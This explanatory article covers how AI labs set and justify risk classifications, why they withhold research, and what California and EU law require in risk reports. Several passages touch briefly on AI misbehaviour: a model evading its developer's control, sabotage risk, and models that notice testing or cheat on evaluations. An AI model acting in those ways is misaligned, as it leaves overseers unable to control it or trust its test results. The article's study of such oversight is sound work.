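# Unpublished research and the technical reports that justify AI risk classifications

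## What is a risk classification, and which documents are meant to justify it?

An AI risk classification is a developer's formal judgement of how dangerous one of its models is in a given area, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or the automation of AI research. The large developers, or labs, make these judgements before they release a model, and increasingly before their own staff use it. The safeguards a model needs depend on its rating. Under its own rules, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, must have protections against misuse in place before it releases a model rated High in cyberattack, but not before it releases one rated lower. The lab publishes the rating and part of the evidence for it in a report, usually called a "system card", that comes out with the model.

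The danger levels come from a safety framework, a set of published rules that each lab writes for itself. A framework defines thresholds (what a model must be able to do to count as more dangerous) and the safeguards that go with them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one since the Seoul AI summit of 2024. The European Union and California now refer to these frameworks in their AI rules, though the companies still write them.

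### One classification from start to finish

In September 2026 OpenAI gave its model Astra the highest rating on its scale for cyberattack. The basis for the rating is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an area closely only if it can describe a plausible path from AI to harm on that scale and can measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and either immediate or beyond repair.

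Three areas meet the test: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion does not, and OpenAI removed it from the framework in 2025. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because fully studying the nuclear risk requires access to classified material. A lab may therefore have no rating for a grave danger.

OpenAI then sets thresholds for each tracked area. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cyberattack if, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general instruction. No lab can test this directly, because that would mean attacking real infrastructure. Labs instead run capability evaluations, which test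 narrower skills as proxies for these abilities.

OpenAI uses two sorts of tests. For automated tests, it decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and more expensive, and can include attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. In both cases the testers try to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. They use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better methods.

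The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, reviews the automated results in an internal Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. Test results alone do not determine the decision, since the framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is reasonable, because a test may be badly built, or a model may do well on it for reasons unrelated to the threat. However, it also prevents outsiders from working out the rating, even if they know every score.

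OpenAI reached its judgement on Astra in two steps. Based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability. A rule-out is an argument that a model has not reached a threshold, and the lack of one does not prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and declared the threshold met in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

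OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and already during development for a Critical model. Staff describe them in a second internal document, the Safeguards Report, which matches each route to harm with a protection, gives evidence that the protection works and estimates the remaining risk. The advisory group assesses the report, and the company's leadership decides. The 2025 framework contained no standard for assessing the safeguards of Critical models. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified one, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after it had lost confidence that Astra was below the Critical threshold. OpenAI completed the last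 step, publication, on 3 September with its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### The levels at the main labs

OpenAI's two levels differ in kind. A High model makes existing dangers considerably worse, while a Critical model opens a route to severe harm that has no precedent. In slightly shortened form, the thresholds are these:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process for a threat without human intervention |
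| Cyberattack | Automates whole operations against reasonably protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

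OpenAI kept using these levels after a rewrite was announced. In November 2026, it rated its GPT-6.2 models against them in the same three areas, as shown by the system card quotations in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with new ones (CB-2). Its threshold for AI research is reached when AI doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace would fit into one (Anthropic, 2026). The speed criterion for OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold gain over 2024. A model could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research and remain well short of OpenAI's Critical level, so "threshold not reached" means different things in the two companies' system cards.

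The consequences also differ. In OpenAI's framework, reaching a threshold triggers a requirement on the company. Since it was rewritten in 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has listed thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, alongside the protections Anthropic itself plans.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the term "critical capability levels" for points at which a model, without countermeasures, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. The last of these is close to the subject that OpenAI had dropped from its own framework a few months earlier.

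Definitions also change within a single lab. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. Version 3.1 clarified the AI research threshold because some readers had taken the earlier wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new weapons to better fit the threat. Both changes may well be improvements, but they make it harder to compare a rating with one from the year before unless the reader checks which wording was in force.

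Classifications also depend heavily on how words such as "meaningful" and "reasonably" are interpreted. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is severe, since the other industries had decades to develop their methods, and the study measures written commitments, not conduct. But the comparison with peers is harder to dismiss, because a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the narrower complaint that OpenAI's framework contains almost nothing on the evaluations themselves, so readers have to look for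 them in the system cards. This is largely right, since the framework describes the types of test and how to run them, but not the scores that would count as a warning.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision on whether to release a model and accept any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership may also decide without the group, which in the framework's phrase has no ability to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions and demand information, and the full board can reverse decisions.

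This arrangement makes one person clearly accountable and allows a quick response to a sudden danger. Its weakness is that the people who want to release the product appoint the people who assess the evidence. The 2025 framework has the advisory group review every deployment within its scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a blog post from November 2026, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, and adds that the group "may" review the company's determinations. This wording is looser than the framework's, though a blog post does not amend the rules.

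Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which did the underlying work. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, left the determination to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Stelling and colleagues found that no other company documented such a risk officer in detail. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management that elects some of its directors, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewer, but this does not give it a vote on the rating. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, plans for dealing with a model near a critical level went to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety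 Council. Stelling and colleagues concluded that across the industry it is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

### The documents a reader will meet

A research paper is meant to establish a finding, and it should describe the method well enough for other researchers to repeat the work or challenge it. A technical report is a lab's account of how it built a model and how well the model performs. Outside referees usually don't review technical reports, and neither kind of document has to contain a risk classification.

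The system card is the document meant to justify a risk classification. It developed from the model card, a much shorter document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* in 2019. They suggested that developers publish a page or two with each trained model, describing its intended uses and how its accuracy varied between groups of people, for instance by sex or skin type. Their main concern was that a model might work badly for some of the people it affected. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card" that covered the model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards around it. Some labs still call this newer kind of report a model card, and the longest now run to hundreds of pages.

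OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is a typical recent example. It gives the ratings on the first page, followed by six points that OpenAI considers most important. Each of the three tracked areas takes up about eleven pages. Many of the later pages cover topics that don't affect the risk level, such as health advice, factual errors and bias. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes the link between tests and ratings easier to follow. It has separate headings for evaluations that bear on High biological capability, evaluations that bear on Critical biological capability, and tests that are only informative.

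A risk report covers the danger a lab's models pose overall, not only the danger from the model it is about to release. Anthropic made such reports a regular part of its policy in February 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had published a forerunner on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, because it was struggling to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its AI research threshold, and the assessment had become more subjective than it liked. Anthropic called the published report the "external-facing version".

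OpenAI has also begun to write about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI treats them as an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

Outsiders do not get the documents that most directly inform the decision. OpenAI's Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report go to the advisory group. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The public gets the system card, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property.

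The public sees a conclusion and some of the evidence, selected by the lab whose model is being assessed. Some selection is unavoidable, because a complete record would overwhelm readers and parts of it could help an attacker. But a small omission can change how readers should interpret the rest. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. Scores from such tests may be too low. Anthropic thought a large error was unlikely and noted that its internal Capability Report disclosed the shortcoming, but people outside the company did not have that report.

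## Why do AI labs withhold research results?

AI labs withhold some research to protect themselves, for example from rivals who would copy it, and some to protect the public, for example from attackers who would learn from it. They often give both reasons at once, and outsiders can rarely tell which one was decisive. The reason affects how far a reader should trust a risk classification, because each one justifies withholding only some kinds of evidence. For example, concern about helping someone build a weapon can justify withholding the details of dangerous advice that a model gave in a test, but not how long the testers worked or how many people took part.

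### From open papers to embargoes

For most of the 2010s, the leading labs published freely. In 2017, Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT models.

The first well-known case was in February 2019, when OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and similar material. Some researchers thought this wise and others called it a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI switched to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions, and it released the full model in November. By then, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms had not appeared, probably in part because similar models were already available.

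Four years later OpenAI did the reverse, selling access to a model while keeping the method secret. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 contained exam results and safety tests but nothing about the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected that to change.

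Anthropic explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules and now waited six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI. Seven current and former research scientists at the lab told the newspaper that vetting had become tougher, and two people familiar with the process said researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the article.

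### Competition

Research is expensive, and rivals can use published results for free. The standard example is Google, which published the transformer architecture that OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times. A related safety argument is that a careful lab that publishes its results may lose its lead to a careless one.

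The same worry affects how labs treat external evaluators. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two people with knowledge of the talks. According to that report, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals. Until at least 5 October 2026, both companies wanted strict control over what these evaluators published, although both had promised them independence the month before. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports and usually just removed secret details. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new firms.

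One objection is that withholding papers does not keep knowledge inside a company, because researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, even if they take no documents. According to figures from the firm Zeki Data, cited in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a quarter of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

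Strict publication rules may lead some researchers to leave. One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer", and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the restrictions were the direct reason some staff left. DeepMind hired about twelve people in these roles for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The embargo probably explains only a small part of this decline. Nolan's interviewees also mentioned large cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, and the most popular destination, Anthropic, has its own policy against publishing such work.

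Competition is a much stronger reason to withhold methods than conclusions. Knowing that a model passed a hacking test does not tell a rival how to build one. The rival does learn that such a model is possible, which is somewhat useful, but once the model is on sale anyone can find that out by using it.

### Misuse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The argument for keeping such information secret is that nobody can take it back once it is published. The problem is acute for risk evidence, because a thorough account of how much a model helps with a weapon would have to describe the help.

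Publishing research can also reduce misuse, since defenders read it too. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) identified what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more. Attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge, would soon find it themselves, or lack the skill to apply it. Defenders gain a lot if a remedy exists, if publication leads more people to look for one, and if everyone at risk can easily adopt it.

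Computer security specialists have long favoured disclosing software flaws, since the maker of a program can often write a patch and send it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same holds for their field. There is no equivalent patch for people who are vulnerable to a new disease. On this reasoning, a lab has a better case for withholding details about biology than about most software flaws. In software, the case for withholding usually lasts only until defenders have had time to make repairs.

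The argument can fail when other people can easily replicate the work. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that GPT-2's staged release was not very useful for this reason, though it might set a helpful precedent. Anthropic had firmer grounds in 2026, when it limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to a group of partners who would use it for cyber defence. By Anthropic's count, the model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times in one test, while its predecessor had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The partners could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, and Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports a delay in that situation.

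A stronger objection is that labs can cite "safety" to withhold almost anything. In 2023, OpenAI cited it for withholding GPT-4's size and hardware, which would not tell a criminal how to hurt anyone. Safety is a convincing reason when a lab names the kind of harm the missing detail could be used to cause and the kind of person who could cause it. Labs can usually do this without revealing the detail.

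### Keeping test questions out of training data

Labs train models on huge amounts of internet text. If that text includes a test and its answers, the model may recall them, and its score no longer measures ability. OpenAI found that this had happened with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models fix bugs in real software. *The Automated Understudy*, by Notes from the Circus, reports that every leading model OpenAI examined in February 2026 could reproduce the original human fix or the wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of a problem and its answer when given only the task's ID number.

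Evaluators outside the labs keep tests secret for the same reason. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, left most of its software tasks unpublished and released a few examples. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, criticised the conclusions METR drew from those tasks, but he could still judge from the examples that the tasks were varied and of high quality.

Withholding questions also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them, and mistakes are common. In the same audit, OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it examined. It recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later because roughly 30% of that benchmark's tasks were faulty too.

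A model that has memorised the answers to a test can look more dangerous than it is, so the lab may apply safeguards it did not need. If faulty questions cause correct answers to be marked wrong, the lab may conclude that a model is below a risk threshold it has actually reached. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent memorisation but makes faulty questions harder for outsiders to find. A lab that does this should therefore publish some examples and explain how it checked the rest.

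### Copying a model through its outputs

A developer can train a cheap model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small version of Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. The result, Alpaca, behaved much like OpenAI's model. The whole project cost less than $600. A model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for distillation. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

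Concern about copying also affects risk evidence, because a model's reasoning often shows what a score cannot, such as that the model suspected it was being tested or reached the right answer by cheating. But Stanford needed tens of thousands of examples to imitate a weak model, and a system card might contain a few dozen transcripts. The risk of copying is a reason to keep complete logs private, but a weak reason to withhold excerpts, particularly when paying customers generate far more text every day.

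### Not speeding up the field

Anthropic said in 2023 that it withheld research because AI was already advancing quickly and publishing would speed it up. Bostrom had provided much of the theory behind this view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and expected the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good.

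Bostrom was concerned about the period around the arrival of very advanced AI. If every developer has the same code and science, they will be close together, and a leader who pauses for safety work will lose the lead. A developer can spend six months on precautions if it is a year ahead, but not if it is two weeks ahead. So he thought openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, might make the race more dangerous, while openness about safety techniques and goals was probably beneficial. He added that whether openness is good depends partly on whose welfare counts, because people alive today gain more from fast progress than later generations do.

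Under the theory, labs have reason to keep training methods secret and to publish safety research. Risk classifications fall between the two because the evidence for a rating is information about both safety and capabilities, and Bostrom was unsure about capabilities information.

There is little evidence that holding back papers has slowed the field. Anthropic kept its first Claude from the public in 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. All the labs, including Anthropic, also encourage their rivals by selling better models. Withholding research is also what a leading company would do for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot tell restraint from ordinary trade secrecy. When labs hide their progress, governments have less warning of what is coming.

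### Avoiding embarrassment and legal trouble

Labs rarely say they withhold research to avoid embarrassment, so the evidence comes from their staff. Three former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the lab was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look worse than others. According to the same account, cited in Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily attributes that decision to a wish not to appear hostile.

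DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a great deal of research with the academic world. It described the change as an attempt to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. Several researchers made their claims independently, though anonymously. The claims concern papers about model performance and don't show that DeepMind suppressed a dangerous-capability result. Still, a company that dislikes publishing poor scores has a similar motive to withhold poor safety test results.

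Labs have some good reasons to be cautious about publishing. No company publishes every unflattering comparison, and staff may write more frankly if they know their doubts will stay internal. Lawyers also worry that a candid sentence will later be cited in court.

Anthropic's stock market flotation in 2026 may have added a legal reason to withhold results. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in the newsletter thezvi that the company is in a quiet period until 14 December, during which US securities law discourages new public statements. If Anthropic published an important internal measurement before then, investors could ask why it was not in the documents for the share sale. This explanation is Mowshowitz's rather than Anthropic's, and he says he does not know how serious the risk is.

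A lab that withholds results to avoid embarrassment hides only bad news, so the remaining results will look more reassuring than they should. Concerns about competition and misuse can lead a lab to hide good news as well.

### OpenAI publishes its loss figures

AI labs normally treat figures on how well their base models (models before any specialised training) predict text as trade secrets, as the Hindustan Times observed. OpenAI had kept its figures secret for years when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, disclosed them for each of its base models on 22 November 2026.

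A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. Testers take text that the model has never seen and check what probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka sets out the standard formula for the average loss over N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss L, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A lower loss is better. OpenAI measured GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and its recent models are below 0.8. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token an average (geometric mean) probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

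Pachocki connected these seemingly small steps with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively. Models below 0.8 brought major advances in cyberattack and mathematics. OpenAI had given its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and they began to produce important results when it moved to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be or whether OpenAI is testing for them.

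Pachocki published because of that uncertainty. A capability evaluation can find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for, while the loss might give warning of a kind of jump that nobody has foreseen. He proposed that labs agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One suitable milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he thought a rush of fundamental advances could come as soon as 2027, and he reported that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

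He conceded that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In Bostrom's terms, this was a bet that openness about capabilities would help labs coordinate more than it would tighten the race. The bet was limited, because OpenAI released neither the size of the models nor the methods that had lowered the loss. The test text also came from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement without its help.

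### How good is the measure?

Pachocki listed four weaknesses himself, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces:

- Labs use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made after the first stage of training. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do and does not lower its perplexity.
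- Nobody knows the lowest possible value. Progress will seem to slow near that floor, although small gains there may mean large leaps in ability.

Outside research supports the first two. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* reports in its abstract that, across 19 models, differences in how they split text into tokens could shift the result by up to 21.6%. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's scale is smaller, at about 8% in both loss and perplexity, so a ranking across labs would mean little without correcting for these differences. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that perplexity will not always favour the more accurate of two models, because gains in confidence, as well as accuracy, can affect the score.

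OpenAI's graph illustrates the third weakness. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. The progress between them came mostly from reasoning and other later training, so anyone who watched only the loss would have missed it. He also relays a concern that OpenAI changed its method of splitting text partway through the series. The philosopher Toby Ord raises another concern, that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of test data.

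### How outsiders responded

Many safety researchers still welcomed the disclosure. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural quantity to track and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. One of her colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity was a better basis for limits than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

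Microsoft followed OpenAI's example and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to the figure for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are comparable because OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test data and both companies split text the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called this a special case and suggested measuring loss per byte of text so that other labs could take part.

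Developers are still some way from agreeing on a common limit. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no developer on record as agreeing to one when the post came out, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. In *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos*, the Spanish technology site Xataka suspected OpenAI of additional motives, such as staying in the news and becoming the standard for other developers. Those motives, if real, do not make the figures less useful.

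The policy advocate Nathan Calvin argued that since OpenAI had released these numbers, they could not be very sensitive commercially, and Anthropic should release its own. This goes a little too far, because OpenAI said that publication had drawbacks it chose to accept, and these may be greater for a company with a different position in the market. Still, the release weakens any claim that a lab cannot publish such figures, and a lab that still refuses now has to explain why its situation differs from OpenAI's.

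### Which reasons cover which evidence

The table groups common kinds of risk evidence by the reasons that can justify withholding them. It omits embarrassment as a reason because accepting it would excuse hiding the results readers most need. Legal duties can restrict the release of any of these kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Reasons that can justify secrecy | What a lab can normally still publish |
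|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Competition, in a few cases such as loss figures; misuse, if a score points attackers to an unprotected weakness | The scores, with the range of error and the score that would have caused concern |
| Test questions | Keeping them out of training data; misuse, for questions about weapons | Some harmless examples, the number of questions and how the lab checked them |
| Test methods | Misuse, if the method would work as instructions; competition, for special elicitation techniques | How much effort the testers made, which tools they had and what they left out |
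| Transcripts of the model's work | Copying through outputs; misuse | Excerpts, and how the lab chose them |
| Training details | Competition; not speeding up the field | Facts that affect the tests, such as whether the training data contained the questions |
| Internal productivity data | Competition; not speeding up the field | Overall figures, with the method and the size of the sample |

Labs protect training details most closely, and readers need them least, because a rating depends on what a model can do and seldom on how the lab built it. Internal productivity data is a harder case, because OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement depends on how much a model helps its researchers. Records of how much faster the staff work are therefore among the most direct evidence available. Publishing them would reveal how quickly the lab is moving, which is much the same commercial secret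 that OpenAI gave up in November 2026, but it would not spoil a test or help anyone build a weapon.

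## What must a lab's report say about a model's risk classification?

A large lab that releases a new AI model in California must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, together with the results. New York will require the same from January 2027. Neither state sets the danger levels or specifies how much evidence a rating needs. Each lab writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise the lab for breaking it. Under the European Union's rules, a lab must give a regulator a much fuller account, including its reasons for releasing the model and samples from the tests. The public gets a shortened version.

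### Who and what California's law covers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) called it probably the broadest transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with the lawmakers' reasons for the law. They wrote that publishing safety frameworks was already customary among labs, but that some labs reported too little or too inconsistently. They also noted that companies research the effects of their technology internally, and thought that more information about what the most advanced models can do would help public trust.

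The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the risk-related duties fall only on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore release one of the world's most capable models without having to publish anything about its dangers.

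A catastrophic risk, under the law, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
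- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

This definition differs from the labs' own scales. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under the law but would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, which requires thousands of victims. The law also lists nuclear weapons, which OpenAI does not rate. It does not list AI self-improvement, which OpenAI does rate, though self-improvement would matter legally if it made a loss of control more likely.

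### What the lab must publish at release

A developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new or substantially modified model, or at the same time. Every covered developer has to give basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk it made under its framework
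- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- any other steps it took to follow the framework for this model

A system card that contains all this is enough. The rating is a result of the assessment, so a lab whose framework includes ratings presumably has to disclose it.

The law requires only "summaries," so a lab doesn't have to publish its test scores, the score that would have caused concern, or how hard its testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. If no outside evaluator took part, the lab only has to say so. The law encourages labs to disclose more but doesn't require it. A reader of a minimal report would therefore learn the lab's conclusion but very little about how the lab reached it. There is still a good argument for a low minimum, because tests go out of date within months and a statute that prescribed them would too.

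SB 53 is more demanding about the framework. A large developer must publish one that describes how it sets and assesses its thresholds, and must then comply with it. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The company still decides what to promise, but it can now be fined for breaking promises that used to be voluntary, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the wording loose. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and continues to describe its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

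The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Large developers must not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks either. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

### What the lab may remove

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted originals for five years.

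Competition and misuse, two of the main reasons labs give for secrecy, fit these grounds easily. Keeping test questions out of training data is not a ground listed in the law, though a lab could probably call its questions trade secrets. Avoiding embarrassment and avoiding speeding up the field are not permitted grounds.

The duty to explain applies only to redactions, so a lab that owes the public a summary can leave out an awkward test result without explaining why. The omission may still be illegal if it makes the summary misleading, but readers would see no blacked-out line or note to show that something is missing. They also have no legal right to see the original that the lab has kept, which is mainly useful to an investigator.

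### Confidential reports and penalties

A lab doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, because the duty to publish begins with release. Large developers must, however, send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office. Only officials who need the information may see it, and it is exempt from the state's public records law. Lawmakers reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on safety incidents, but the law does not require that report to cover these summaries.

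A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, doesn't report a serious incident, or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Even for the smallest company in this category, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. A lab may worry more about a public finding that it broke its own safety rules.

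The law could also lose force because, by its own terms, it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 that aimed to block state AI safety legislation.

### The European Union's model report

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

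The part of the code that deals with dangerous capabilities is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. Among other things, the report has to contain:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
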